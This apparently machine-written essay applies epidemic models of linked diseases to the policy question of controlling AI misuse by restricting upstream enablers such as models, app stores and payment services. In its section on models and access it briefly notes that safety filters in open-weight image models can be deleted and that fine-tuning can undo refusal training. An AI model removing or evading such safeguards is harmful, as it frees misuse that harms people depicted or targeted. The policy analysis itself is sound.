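# Controlling a harm by restricting its prerequisite: linked epidemics and AI misuse

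## Prerequisites in epidemics and in AI misuse

Hepatitis D is a liver disease that occurs only in people with hepatitis B, because the hepatitis D virus needs the hepatitis B virus to replicate. About 12 million people live with hepatitis D, according to the World Health Organization's *Hepatitis D* (2025). The hepatitis B vaccine prevents both infections.

A "nudify" app turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual picture. Its maker needs three prerequisites: an AI model that can produce the picture, a distributor such as an app store, and a payment service. In *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project counted 135 of these apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, with a total of 5.5 billion downloads.

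In both cases, a harm comes at the end of a chain of events, and people can try to prevent it by acting early in the chain (*upstream*) or late (*downstream*). A health service can vaccinate against hepatitis B or treat hepatitis D. A government can put pressure on the suppliers of an image app, or it can order the removal of the pictures and prosecute the people who made them. One upstream measure may prevent many later harms. But most people use image models, app stores and payment services legitimately, and a restriction limits them too. This lost legitimate use is the restriction's *collateral cost*. When does restricting the earlier step control the later harm, and when does it involve less expense and disruption than acting on the harm itself?

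Epidemiology has exact mathematical answers to a version of the first question, but applying them to AI misuse is an argument by analogy, not an established theory. The analogy has some precedent outside medicine. *One pathogen does not an epidemic make* (Hébert-Dufresne, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) lists rumours, innovations and social movements among the things modelled as contagions, though it criticises each field for keeping its models to itself. *Interacting epidemics and coinfection on contact networks* (Newman and Ferrario, 2013) suggests a commercial use for its model of two linked diseases. Nobody buys a phone app without a phone, and where buyers recommend products to one another, purchases can spread much as infections do. AI misuse resembles disease less closely. People do not literally catch it from each other, and a person who misuses a model has intentions, which a virus lacks,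 so some of the epidemic mathematics may not apply.

### How a disease spreads through a population

Most epidemic models are based on the *susceptible-infective-recovered* (SIR) model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It sorts the population into three groups: susceptible people, who have not had the disease and can catch it; infective people, who have it and can pass it on; and recovered people, who have had it and can no longer catch or spread it. The last group also includes the dead, so the R sometimes stands for "removed". Because people move through the groups in only one direction, the model suits a disease like influenza, which spreads fast and leaves survivors immune, better than one that confers only brief immunity.

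Write *s*, *i* and *r* for the fractions of the population in the three groups. The model is then

ds/dt = −βsi,  di/dt = βsi − γi,  dr/dt = γi

where β is the rate at which an infective person makes contacts close enough to transmit the disease, and γ is the rate at which infective people recover. New infections require a meeting between an infective person and a susceptible one, hence the product *si*. At the start of an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, *s* is close to 1, and the infective group changes at the rate (β − γ)*i*. It grows if β is larger than γ and shrinks if β is smaller.

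The ratio β/γ is the *basic reproduction number*, R0, the average number of people whom one infective person infects while everyone else is susceptible. If infective people make one such contact every two days and stay infective for four days, R0 is 2. Each generation of cases is larger than the one before if R0 is above 1, and the outbreak dies out if it is below 1.

These equations assume a *fully mixed* population, in which an infective person is equally likely to infect anyone. Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, considers this inaccurate for most diseases, since each person meets only a small part of the population and some people meet far more others than most do. The alternative is a *contact network*, which represents each person as a point and joins any two people who might infect one another with a line, such as relatives, colleagues or passengers on the same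 bus. The disease may or may not cross a given line. A person's *degree* is the number of lines they have.

The *transmissibility* of a disease, T, is the probability that an infected person passes it to a given contact at some point during the illness. If the risk runs at a constant rate λ per day for τ days, then T = 1 − e^(−λτ). For example, a rate of 0.1 per day over five days gives a T of about 0.39. This is less than 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 because a contact can catch the disease only once. A mask lowers λ and a drug that shortens the illness lowers τ, so the model represents both as a lower T. When there are two diseases, T1 is the transmissibility of the first and T2 that of the second.

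Whether an epidemic is possible on a network depends on both T and the degrees. Suppose everyone has exactly four contacts and the network is otherwise random. A newly infected person caught the disease from one of their four contacts, which leaves three others to infect, so they infect 3T people on average. The disease can take off only if 3T is greater than 1, so the *epidemic threshold* is T = 1/3. Below this threshold the disease dies out. Above it, the disease can reach a sizeable share of the population, but it won't always do so, because the first case may happen to infect nobody.

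The average number of contacts is a poor guide to the threshold. If half the population has one contact each and the other half has seven, the average is still four, but seven out of every eight line-ends belong to the well-connected half. An infection that travels along a line therefore usually reaches someone with six further contacts. Onward infections average 5.25T, so the threshold falls to about 0.19. A disease with a T of 0.25 would die out in the first population but could spread widely in the second. For random networks, Newman derives a threshold equal to the average of *k* divided by the average of *k*(*k* − 1), where *k* is a person's degree. People with many contacts raise the second average more than the first, which lowers the threshold.

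### AI models, access to them, and misuse

An *AI model* is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn inputs into outputs, such as a written description into a picture. Its *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

Some companies release their models' weights and others don't. A *hosted model* stays under its provider's control, and people use it through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. Because every request goes through the provider's service, the provider can monitor use, close accounts or withdraw the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this lets researchers without much money study and adapt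 such models, developers build versions for minority languages, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. It also means that no one can recall a released model. Hosting sites can take the files down, which deters casual users, but copies already downloaded keep working.

Open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, depending on the capability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports a steep rise in misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and sexual images, and links many of the incidents to openly downloadable models.

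Developers commonly add *safeguards* to a model, such as training that makes it refuse harmful requests and filters that block certain inputs or outputs. Users of a hosted model have to find a way around these safeguards, but users of an open-weight model can often remove them. For example, users could disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*).

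*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on chosen data to change what it does. Developers might fine-tune a general model on radiological images to make it better at reading scans. The same technique can undo a model's training to refuse, or specialise the model for a harmful task. Fine-tuning is far cheaper than building a leading model, which now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some providers let customers fine-tune models that the provider hosts. Anyone with the data and computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model unobserved.

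An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. It does this largely through *tool use*, in which the model sends commands to other software, such as a web browser or an email account, reads the results and chooses the next command. A model without tools can draft a fraudulent email, but it needs access to an email account to send it, read the victim's reply and answer. Access to each tool is therefore an upstream step that somebody can grant or withhold separately from access to the model.

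Anderljung and Hazell define *misuse* as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Directing an agent to break into a company's systems and delete its files is misuse, but an agent deleting them by mistake is a malfunction. The definition is still somewhat imprecise because what counts as harmful depends on one's values, so they consider only cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful.

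They also divide misuse into a sequence called the *Misuse Chain*, in which somebody acquires the necessary capabilities, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. Some of these capabilities may not involve AI. A model may propose a new toxin, but somebody still has to obtain the ingredients and make it. A propaganda campaign on social media needs accounts that look authentic. Chemical arms control already targets the first stage of the chain. Much of the export regime around the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts dangerous chemicals and their precursors more than it restricts knowledge of how toxic they are or how to make them. Any upstream input to a misuse, AI or otherwise, is an *enabler*.

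### Strict prerequisites and facilitators

Enablers differ in how much the later step depends on them. A *strict prerequisite* is a step without which the later step cannot happen. A *facilitator* makes the later step easier or more likely but is not required for it. Hepatitis B is a strict prerequisite for hepatitis D. HIV is a facilitator for many other infections because it weakens the immune system and so raises the risk of catching them, but people without HIV catch them too.

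Let p1 be the probability of the harm when the enabler is present and p0 the probability when it is absent. For a strict prerequisite, p0 is zero, so removing the enabler eliminates the harm. For a facilitator, p0 is between zero and p1, and removing it prevents only the share (p1 − p0)/p1 of the harm, ignoring any effect on onward spread. For example, if removing a facilitator lowers the probability from 10% to 4%, it prevents six in ten cases, and even perfect enforcement would not prevent the other four.

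AI researchers study a closely related quantity called *uplift*, which is the extra ability to cause harm that AI gives a person beyond the other means available. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with an AI model and a comparison group attempts it without, perhaps with ordinary internet access. If the comparison group never succeeds, the model looks like a strict prerequisite for people with that skill and those resources. If the comparison group succeeds fairly often, the model is a facilitator. The result can depend on who takes part, since a trained chemist may need no help with a task that a novice could not begin alone.

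Whether an enabler is a strict prerequisite or a facilitator can also depend on how the enabler is described. A nudify app needs an image model, but not any particular one. If one provider cuts off the app's maker, the maker can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model. This switching, called *substitution*, makes each single model a facilitator even though image models as a class are a strict prerequisite. Payment is ambiguous in a different way. The app could produce pictures for free, so no single picture depends on a payment service, but a business funded by subscriptions does.

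Some prerequisites must be met every time, and others only once. A person who misuses a hosted model needs the provider's service each time, so the provider can end the misuse after it has started, but a person who downloads an open-weight model needs access to the files only once. Restricting a one-time prerequisite does not stop anyone who has already met it. For example, nudify apps kept working on the Tech Transparency Project's test phones after Apple and Google had removed them from their stores. Similarly, WHO notes that hepatitis B vaccination does not protect people who already carry hepatitis B against hepatitis D.

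Newman and Ferrario model a strict, one-off prerequisite, in which the second disease can infect only people who have already had the first and recovered. They describe this as a simplification of the more general situation, in which people who have escaped the first disease are less likely to catch the second but still can. With this simplification, they can solve the model exactly and show that suppressing the first disease can stop the second. They leave facilitators, which are probably more common than strict prerequisites in AI misuse, to future work.

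## A disease that infects only people who have had another disease

In Newman and Ferrario's model, a health service can stop the second disease by making it harder to pass on, which lowers T2, or by lowering T1 until too few people catch the first disease to sustain the second. The model gives the exact reduction each method requires. Lowering T1 sometimes stops the second disease while the first is still common.

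### The assumptions

Both diseases spread over the same contact network. Newman and Ferrario build it with the *configuration model*, in which the modeller chooses how many contacts each person has and then joins people up at random. The number of contacts can vary as widely as it does in a real population. Because people are joined at random, two contacts of the same person almost never know each other in a large population. This is unrealistic, but it allows the model to be solved exactly.

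The first disease starts with one randomly chosen person. Everyone who catches it stays infectious for the same length of time and then recovers. If illnesses varied in length, people who were ill longer would tend to infect more of their contacts, so T1 alone would no longer describe the spread exactly.

The second disease starts only after the first has died out, and then spreads among the people who have recovered from the first. Because both diseases spread through the same contacts, the model best suits pairs that spread in the same way, such as two airborne diseases or two sexually transmitted ones.

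People do not normally recover from HIV, but they are much more likely to transmit it in the first few weeks of infection than later. Newman and Ferrario therefore argue that the "recovered" group can represent people in the later stage, at least in some populations.

### How many people catch each disease

For a person *i* and one of their contacts *j*, *u* is the probability that *j* catches the first disease from somebody other than *i*. The calculation has to leave out infections that *j* caught from *i*, because *j* cannot pass those back to *i*. Newman and Ferrario do this by removing *i* from the network, a technique from statistical physics called the *cavity method*.

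Person *i* catches the disease from *j* only if *j* has it and passes it on, which happens with probability *u*T1. With *k* contacts, *i* escapes all of them with probability (1 − *u*T1)^*k*. If p_k is the fraction of people who have *k* contacts, the fraction of the population that catches the first disease is

S1 = 1 − g0(1 − *u*T1), where g0(z) = Σ p_k z^*k*

The function g0 is a *generating function*, which here is just a compact way to average over people with different numbers of contacts.

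The same reasoning gives *u*, with one change. Contact *j* must catch the disease from one of their other contacts, so what matters is how many contacts *j* has besides *i*. This number is *j*'s *excess degree*. Its distribution differs from p_k because a line is more likely to lead to a well-connected person. If g1 is the generating function for the excess degree, then

*u* = 1 − g1(1 − *u*T1)

Here *u* appears on both sides because *j*'s risk depends on the risks of *j*'s own contacts. The equation can rarely be rearranged to give *u* directly, but repeated substitution solves it.

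For example, in a *Poisson network* every pair of people has the same small chance of being in contact. If the average number of contacts is *c*, then g0 and g1 are both e^(*c*(z − 1)), so S1 equals *u* and the equation becomes *u* = 1 − e^(−*c*T1*u*). If *c* is 3 and T1 is 0.6, an initial guess of 0.5 for *u* gives 0.59, substituting that gives 0.66, and further rounds settle at 0.73. An epidemic of the first disease therefore infects 73% of this population. In this model S1 is also the probability that a single case starts an epidemic, so 27% of introductions die out without causing one.

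The second disease is harder to analyse because it matters how each person caught the first. Suppose that *i* and *j* have both had the first disease. If *j* would have caught it even without *i*, at least one of *j*'s other contacts had it too, and that contact might now give *j* the second disease. But if *j* caught the first disease only because *i* passed it on, *j* may have no other contact who had it. In that case *j* is less likely to catch the second disease from someone else and pass it to *i*.

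On the Poisson network with T1 at 0.6, the model's equations imply that a contact who would have caught the first disease anyway has on average 3.2 further contacts who had it, compared with 1.4 for a contact whom only *i* infected.

Newman and Ferrario therefore count the two kinds of contact separately. Suppose *i* has *k* contacts, and *m* of them would have caught the first disease without *i*. Each contact is in this group with probability *u*. At least one of the *m* passes the disease to *i* with probability 1 − (1 − T1)^*m*. Once infected, *i* passes it to each of the other *k* − *m* contacts with probability T1. The number infected in this way is *m*′.

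Let *v* be the probability that a given one of the *m* contacts catches the second disease from somebody other than *i*, and let *w* be the same probability for one of the *m*′ contacts. Then *i* escapes the second disease with probability (1 − *v*T2)^*m* × (1 − *w*T2)^*m*′. Averaging this probability over everyone who had the first disease and subtracting the result from one gives S2, the fraction of them who catch the second. The fraction of the whole population that catches both is S1 × S2.

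Finding *v* and *w* takes another round of repeated substitution. With T1 at 0.6 and T2 at 0.4 on the Poisson network, *v* is about 0.28 and *w* is about 0.11. S2 equals *v* on this kind of network, so about 28% of the people who had the first disease, or about 20% of the population, catch the second.

### The two thresholds

Just above the first disease's threshold, *u* is tiny, and the equation for *u* reduces to *u* = *u*T1 × g1′(1). The quantity g1′(1), the slope of g1 at 1, is the average excess degree. The equation holds for a non-zero *u* only if

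T1* = 1/g1′(1)

where the asterisk marks a threshold. This is the single-disease threshold from Newman's earlier work in a different notation. In a Poisson network where people average three contacts, the average excess degree is also 3, so T1* is 1/3.

The same step for the second disease produces two linked equations, one for *v* and one for *w*. On the Poisson network with T1 at 0.6 they are

*v* = T2(2.68*v* + 0.48*w*)
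*w* = T2(0.88*v* + 0.48*w*)

Each coefficient is an average number of contacts. For instance, a contact who would have caught the first disease anyway has 2.68 further contacts of the same kind and infects another 0.48 who would otherwise have escaped. These two numbers sum to the 3.2 above, after rounding.

As T2 rises from zero, the equations first have a non-zero solution when 1/T2 equals the larger *eigenvalue* of this two-by-two table of coefficients. The eigenvalue is the average number of contacts whom each new case of the second disease could go on to infect, once the mix of the two kinds of contact has settled down. Here it is 2.86, so T2* is 1/2.86, or 0.35. For any configuration-model network,

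T2* = 2 / (τ + √(τ² − 4Δ))

where τ = g1′(1) − (1 − 2T1) g1′(1 − *u*T1) and Δ = T1² g1′(1) g1′(1 − *u*T1). The formula applies only if the first disease causes an epidemic. Otherwise the second cannot cause one at any value of T2.

Ball, Lashari and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling the spread of two successive SIR epidemics*, reach the same threshold by another method. Their model is more general: the second disease can infect anyone, but how easily it passes from one person to another depends on whether each of them had the first disease. Newman and Ferrario's model is the special case in which the second disease can pass only between people who both had the first. Ball and colleagues prove their result for a branching tree that approximates the early spread, and argue less formally that it also holds for the network itself.

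The second disease's threshold, T2*, is never lower than the first's, T1*. If everyone had caught the first disease, the second could spread through the whole network, and its threshold would equal T1*. In practice some people escape the first disease, and losing them and their connections from the second disease's network can only make the second disease harder to sustain.

At the other extreme, when T1 is barely above T1*, T2* is close to 1, so the second disease needs near-certain transmission to spread widely. This is because the people who caught the first disease are connected by long, thin chains with few alternative routes, and almost any failure to transmit breaks a chain.

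### Both diseases on a Poisson network

Newman and Ferrario work through the Poisson network with an average of three contacts. The general formula simplifies to

T2* = 2 / (*c*[*u* + 2T1(1 − *u*) + √(*u*² + 4T1(1 − T1)*u*(1 − *u*))])

They use it to draw a *phase diagram*, a map of which combinations of T1 and T2 let neither, one or both diseases spread. If T1 is below 1/3, neither disease spreads. To the right of that line, a curve divides the combinations in which only the first disease spreads from those in which both do. The paper shows the curve as a graph, and solving the formula gives these points on it:

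| T1 | Share of population catching the first disease | T2 above which the second disease spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 9% | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 31% | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 58% | 0.38 |
| 0.60 | 73% | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 88% | 0.34 |
| 1.00 | 94% | 0.33 |

As T1 rises, the threshold for the second disease falls steeply at first and then flattens. Lowering T1 from 1 to 0.8 hardly changes the threshold, because nearly everyone with several contacts still catches the first disease. But lowering T1 only from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the threshold from 0.47 to 0.65.

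The paper's main example fixes T2 at 0.4 and varies T1. The first disease spreads when T1 exceeds 1/3, but it infects too few people to sustain the second until T1 exceeds about 0.46, a threshold calculated from the formula. At that threshold, the first disease infects half the population.

Newman and Ferrario checked their solution against simulations. For each value of T1, they averaged results from 100 networks of a million people each, and the outbreak sizes agreed closely with the equations. The simulations used the same kind of random network that the equations assume, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show that the model fits a real population.

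### Two ways to stop the second disease

Suppose both diseases are spreading on this network, with T1 at 0.6. The table compares the upstream and downstream routes for a second disease that spreads fairly easily (T2 = 0.4) and one that spreads very easily (T2 = 0.8). All the figures are calculations from Newman and Ferrario's equations, not results that they report. The table also shows how much a drug would have to shorten the illness to achieve each reduction, based on the formula T = 1 − e^(−λτ).

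| Starting point | Reduction that stops the second disease | Cut in illness length needed | Share still catching the first disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 = 0.6, T2 = 0.4 | T2 to 0.35 | 16% | 73% |
| T1 = 0.6, T2 = 0.4 | T1 to 0.46 | 32% | 50% |
| T1 = 0.6, T2 = 0.8 | T2 to 0.35 | 73% | 73% |
| T1 = 0.6, T2 = 0.8 | T1 to 0.34 | 55% | 2.5% |

If T2 is 0.4, the second disease is already close to its threshold. Targeting it directly requires a smaller reduction than targeting the first disease, but targeting the first disease also keeps nearly a quarter of the population from catching that disease.

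If T2 is 0.8, the upstream route needs the smaller reduction, but it lowers T1 almost to 1/3, which nearly eliminates the first disease. Upstream control that leaves the first disease widespread therefore works only if the second disease was not spreading very easily to begin with.

Lowering T1 helps even if it stays above the threshold. With T2 at 0.4, lowering T1 from 0.6 to 0.5 cuts the share of the population that catches the second disease from about 20% to about 8%, while the share that catches the first falls from 73% to 58%. The second disease declines proportionally far more because fewer people can catch it, and those who can are less well connected to one another.

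A health service could also combine the two routes. Lowering T1 to 0.5 raises the threshold for the second disease to 0.38, so a T2 of 0.4 would then need only a slight reduction. These figures don't determine which route is cheaper, since cutting T1 by a given percentage may cost far more or far less than cutting T2 by the same percentage.

*An exact N-strain epidemic model using bond percolation* (Mann, Smith and colleagues, 2022) solves a model with any number of diseases, each of which can infect only people who have had all the earlier ones. No outbreak can be larger than the one before it, and if one disease fails to spread, all the later ones fail too, so suppressing the first disease protects against all the others. In an example with four diseases on a Poisson network with an average of four contacts, each later disease infects fewer people than the one before and needs a higher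 T1 to spread. The last disease is therefore the first to disappear as T1 falls.

### Why random mixing gives the wrong threshold

A simpler calculation ignores the network and assumes that people meet at random. A person with the second disease would pass it to an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 people if everyone could catch it. If only a fraction S1 of the population can, the average falls to 1.2 × S1. This exceeds 1 only if the first disease has infected more than 83% of the population, which requires a T1 of about 0.72. In the network model, the threshold is a T1 of 0.46, at which the first disease has infected only 50% of the population.

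The people who have had the first disease form one connected group, because each of them except the first case caught it from a contact. The second disease can infect only people in this group. Assuming random mixing is wrong because it scatters them evenly through the population. They also tend to have more contacts than average, since people with many contacts are more likely to be infected.

The same equations give the size of the error. When T1 is 0.46, people who had the first disease have an average of 3.7 contacts, compared with 3 in the whole population, and 78% of those contacts also had it. On average, they therefore have about 2.9 contacts who could catch the second disease, while assuming random mixing gives only 1.5.

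A health service that assumed random mixing would stop lowering T1 too soon. If it lowered T1 from 0.8 to 0.7, it would expect a second disease with a T2 of 0.4 to die out, but in the network model that disease could still infect more than a fifth of the population.

More sophisticated approximations can make a similar mistake. Ball and colleagues examine a method that Bansal and Meyers used to study partial immunity. The method builds a new random network from the people who were still susceptible after a first epidemic. This network has the right number of people and contacts, but it does not keep everyone infected in the first epidemic in one connected group, so the results are not exact even for a very large population.

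Assumptions about how people mix can also mislead when there is only one disease. In Newman's example, where a few people have far more contacts than the rest, the network model gives a threshold of 0.329, while a fully mixed model with the same average number of new infections per case gives 0.558.

### Networks with a few very well-connected people

In some networks neither disease has a threshold. In a *power-law* network, the fraction of people with *k* contacts is proportional to *k*^(−α), where α is the *exponent*. Most people have few contacts, but a small number of *hubs* have very many, and a lower exponent means more hubs. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied such networks in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* to explain how computer viruses spread, and found that an infection could persist however weakly it spread.

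The formula for T1* shows why. The average excess degree depends on the average of *k*², which the hubs dominate. If the exponent is below 3, the average of *k*² grows without limit as the network gets larger, so 1/g1′(1) shrinks to zero. Whatever the value of T1, some hub has enough contacts to keep the disease going.

Newman and Ferrario show that the threshold for the second disease is also zero. The second disease can infect only people who have had the first, but they include nearly all the biggest hubs, because a person with *k* contacts catches the first disease with probability 1 − (1 − *u*T1)^*k*, which approaches 1 as *k* grows. The hubs therefore drive the second threshold to zero, as they did the first, and no uniform reduction in T1 or T2 eliminates either disease.

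This is less alarming than it sounds, for three reasons. First, a possible epidemic can still be small. As T1 approaches zero, so does the share of the population that catches the first disease, and the second disease can never infect more people than the first. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, which models a single infection, likewise finds that prevalence is exponentially small when the spreading rate is low, and uses this to explain why most computer viruses stay rare.

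Second, the threshold is exactly zero only in an infinitely large network, and real people have a limited number of contacts. If the exponent is 2.5 and nobody has more than 100 contacts, the formula for T1* gives a threshold of about 0.15. If the limit is 10,000 contacts, the threshold is about 0.013. The limit may be low for diseases that need close physical contact and very high for things that spread online.

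Third, a health service can give priority to the hubs, the people with the most contacts. *Halting viruses in scale-free networks* analyses policies that are more likely to cure an infected person the more contacts that person has. Even a slight bias towards the hubs restores a threshold above zero, and a stronger bias raises it. The result is for one disease, but the reasoning should also apply to linked diseases, because the second disease depends on the same hubs having caught the first. An upstream measure on this kind of network should concentrate on the hubs.

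### When people's contacts know each other

A person's contacts are often in contact with each other, as relatives and colleagues are, but the configuration model rules this out. Three people who are all in contact form a triangle, and a network with many triangles is *clustered*. *Cooperative coinfection dynamics on clustered networks* (Mann, Smith and colleagues, 2020) adds triangles to Newman and Ferrario's model. The first disease can travel round a triangle in several ways, so the calculation is longer, with eight probabilities in place of *v* and *w*.

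Adding triangles to Poisson networks with an average of two contacts lowered the thresholds of both diseases. It reduced the size of the first outbreak but increased the share of the population that caught both diseases. It also narrowed the range of T1 in which the first disease spreads without the second, so in such a population it is harder for a health service to eliminate the second disease while the first persists.

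The result does not hold for all clustered networks. Mann and colleagues also tried power-law networks with a cutoff that makes very large hubs rare. In these networks, triangles again lowered both thresholds but reduced the share of people who caught both diseases. In a third version, where only people with exactly three contacts belonged to triangles, clustering raised both thresholds and reduced coinfection. The paper compares this arrangement to social distancing, in which people with few contacts keep to small bubbles.

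These effects are also hard to attribute to triangles alone, because adding triangles to a Poisson network changes how likely well-connected people are to meet each other. Mann and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the lower threshold for a single disease on such networks to this change. The safest conclusion is that the gap between the two thresholds depends on the details of people's contacts, and that figures from a Poisson network should not be used to set a target for a real population.

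### What the model leaves out

Newman and Ferrario's model predicts how many people eventually catch each disease, but not how quickly. It assumes that the second disease starts spreading only after the first has finished, so their relative speeds have no effect in the model. That assumption doesn't fit hepatitis D, which requires a current hepatitis B infection rather than a past one.

*A re-entrant phase transition in the survival of secondary infections on networks* (Moore, Mörters and Rogers, 2018) models this kind of dependence. Two diseases spread at the same time on a Poisson network. Only people who currently have the first can catch the second, and they lose the second when they recover from the first. The paper mainly considers diseases with the same ratio of infection rate to recovery rate, so that they differ only in how quickly people catch them and recover.

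The second disease survives only if the two speeds are fairly close. If the first disease is much faster, people recover from it before they can pass on the second. If the second is much faster, it spreads through the people who currently have the first disease and dies out before the first reaches anyone new. The greater the mismatch in either direction, the more contacts people need for the second disease to survive, and for large mismatches this number rises in proportion to the mismatch.

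This suggests a form of upstream control that Newman and Ferrario's model lacks. Doubling both the infection rate and the recovery rate of the first disease leaves that disease's chance of spreading unchanged, but it could eliminate the second disease by shortening the time in which people can catch it. The prediction is less reliable when the first disease is much faster than the second. In Moore and colleagues' simulations with 10,000 people, a few very large outbreaks of the second disease still occurred beyond the point where they predicted it would die out.

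Diseases that spread at the same time can also help each other spread, whereas in Newman and Ferrario's model only the second disease is helped. In that model, each outbreak grows smoothly from zero as its disease passes the threshold, so a health service that narrowly misses its target faces a small epidemic. If two diseases raise each other's transmissibility, a narrow miss could be much more harmful. According to Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, a slight increase in transmission can then take the diseases from almost no cases to a large epidemic. Many infected people are in contact with someone whom they could infect only if the other disease arrived as well, and when it does, many of these delayed transmissions can follow.

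The model also leaves out costs, so it shows which reductions would work but not which one a health service should choose. It covers only strict prerequisites. If even a few people can catch the second disease without the first, lowering T1 no longer guarantees that the second disease will die out.

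## When the first infection helps the second but is not required

HIV helps tuberculosis spread but is not required for it, so eliminating HIV would stop tuberculosis only where tuberculosis could not keep spreading without HIV. Whether controlling the first infection also controls the second depends on how much the first helps the second, how easily the second spreads, and whether the second affects the first in return.

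### A one-line test

The following model is a simplification devised for this comparison, not a published result. Suppose that people mix at random. Let R2 be the average number of people whom someone with the second disease would infect if everyone had had the first, and let S1 be the share of the population that has had it. Everyone else is ε times as susceptible to the second disease, where ε lies between 0 and 1. Someone with the second disease then infects on average

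R2[S1 + ε(1 − S1)]

people at the start of an outbreak. If ε is 0, the first disease is a strict prerequisite, and if ε is 1, it makes no difference. Eliminating the first disease leaves εR2, so upstream control is enough only if εR2 is below 1.

If R2 is 3 and ε is 0.2, eliminating the first disease lowers the second disease's reproduction number to 0.6, and the second disease dies out. If ε is 0.5, the number falls to 1.5 and the second disease persists, but upstream control still helps. In the SIR model, a disease with a reproduction number of 3 infects 94% of the population, and one with 1.5 infects 58%. Upstream control also lowers the cut in transmission that direct measures must achieve to stop the second disease, from two thirds if everyone has had the first disease to one third if nobody has.

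When ε is 0.2, removing the facilitator lowers the risk from each exposure by 80%. This is enough to prevent the whole epidemic, because each case then causes fewer than one new case on average. If the harm did not spread from person to person, removing the facilitator would prevent only 80% of cases.

A health service may not need to eliminate the first disease completely. The second dies out once S1 falls below (1/R2 − ε)/(1 − ε), which gives these targets:

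| ε | Target for S1 if R2 = 1.5 | Target for S1 if R2 = 3 | Target for S1 if R2 = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 26% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 17% | none is low enough |
| 0.5 | 33% | none is low enough | none is low enough |

The targets are probably too lenient for a real population because they assume random mixing. The same assumption made the target too lenient when the first infection was required.

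*Pathways to explosive transitions in interacting contagion dynamics* (Lamata-Otín, Gómez-Gardeñes and Soriano-Paños, 2023) derives an equivalent threshold for two infections that spread at the same time and leave no immunity. In one example, each case of the second infection would cause only 0.8 new cases unaided, but people who have the first are eight times as susceptible to the second. The second infection passes the test because 0.8 is below 1, but by the paper's formula it spreads whenever more than 3.6% of the population has the first. Stopping the second by controlling the first would therefore require nearly eliminating the first.

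### Treating a parasite to slow HIV

*Treating cofactors can reverse the expansion of a primary disease epidemic* (Gibson, Li and Remold, 2010) applies similar reasoning to HIV and genital schistosomiasis. Parasitic worms cause schistosomiasis, which people catch from infested water. The genital form leaves sores through which HIV can enter, and men who have both infections carry more HIV in their blood and semen. This makes genital schistosomiasis a *cofactor*, a condition that affects the spread of another disease, and it is cheap and easy to treat.

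The model sorts people into four groups: those with neither infection, only schistosomiasis, only HIV, or both. For simplicity, it has schistosomiasis spread through contact between people rather than through water, as it really does. Treatment cures a fixed proportion of carriers each year. In the simulations, schistosomiasis makes people four times as susceptible to HIV, and makes people with HIV three times as infectious. When someone with only schistosomiasis encounters someone with both infections, the rate of HIV infection is six times the basic rate.

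Without schistosomiasis, a person with HIV infects others at a rate of 0.08 a year and people with HIV die at a rate of 0.06 a year, so the number of people with HIV keeps growing. But the population grows too, and the *share* of people with HIV rises only if the infection rate exceeds 0.10, the sum of the birth rate and the death rate from AIDS. The "reversal" in the paper's title is therefore a fall in the infected share, while the number of cases still rises.

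In the model without schistosomiasis, a population that starts with 1,000 people, 100 of whom have HIV, grows to about 12,700 after 70 years, and about 300 of them (2.4%) have HIV. In the comparison case, which uses the higher transmission rate estimated for sub-Saharan Africa, about 75% of the population has HIV by then.

The model's equations also imply that HIV's share shrinks towards zero only if treatment reduces schistosomiasis carriers to about 3% of the population. Less treatment slows the spread of HIV without reversing it. The paper gives two values for the rate at which schistosomiasis spreads, 0.12 in the text and 0.2 in its list of parameters, which imply that 50% or 70% of the population carries the parasite without treatment. The 3% threshold applies with either value, but reaching it takes a cure rate of about 6% a year with the lower value and about 13% with the higher.

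Even this result depends on a favourable estimate of the basic rate. Gibson and colleagues took their figure of 0.08 from HIV data on American soldiers and mothers, who probably have few cofactors. Their second method, based on the risk per sexual act, gave 0.11. At that rate, the share of people with HIV would rise even if nobody had schistosomiasis. The simulations also attribute the whole gap between American and African transmission rates to one parasite, although the populations differ in many other ways.

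Gibson and colleagues present the simulations as qualitative because the model leaves out age, sex and the stages of HIV infection. The model shows that treating a cofactor could work, but experiments are needed to test whether it does, such as the randomised trials that treated genital herpes to prevent HIV.

### When each infection helps the other

In that model, schistosomiasis affects HIV but HIV does not affect schistosomiasis. In other pairs, each infection helps the other. For example, syphilis causes sores that make HIV easier to transmit, and HIV helps syphilis progress and spread.

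*Outbreaks of coinfections* (Chen, Ghanbarnejad and colleagues, 2013) models two equally infectious diseases in a fully mixed population. People who recover from one disease are immune to it, but anyone who has or has had one is C times as susceptible to the other. If C is below 2, the diseases behave much like a single disease and an epidemic just above the threshold is small, but if C is above 2, the epidemic can jump from almost nothing to a large share of the population.

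The number 2 comes from counting the people whom disease A can still infect. Suppose two people catch their first infection, one with A and the other with B. The person who caught A is now immune to it, and the person who caught B is C times as susceptible to A as before. One person with susceptibility C has therefore replaced two people with ordinary susceptibility, which speeds up the spread of A only if C is more than 2. In that case, each new infection makes further infections more likely until few susceptible people remain.

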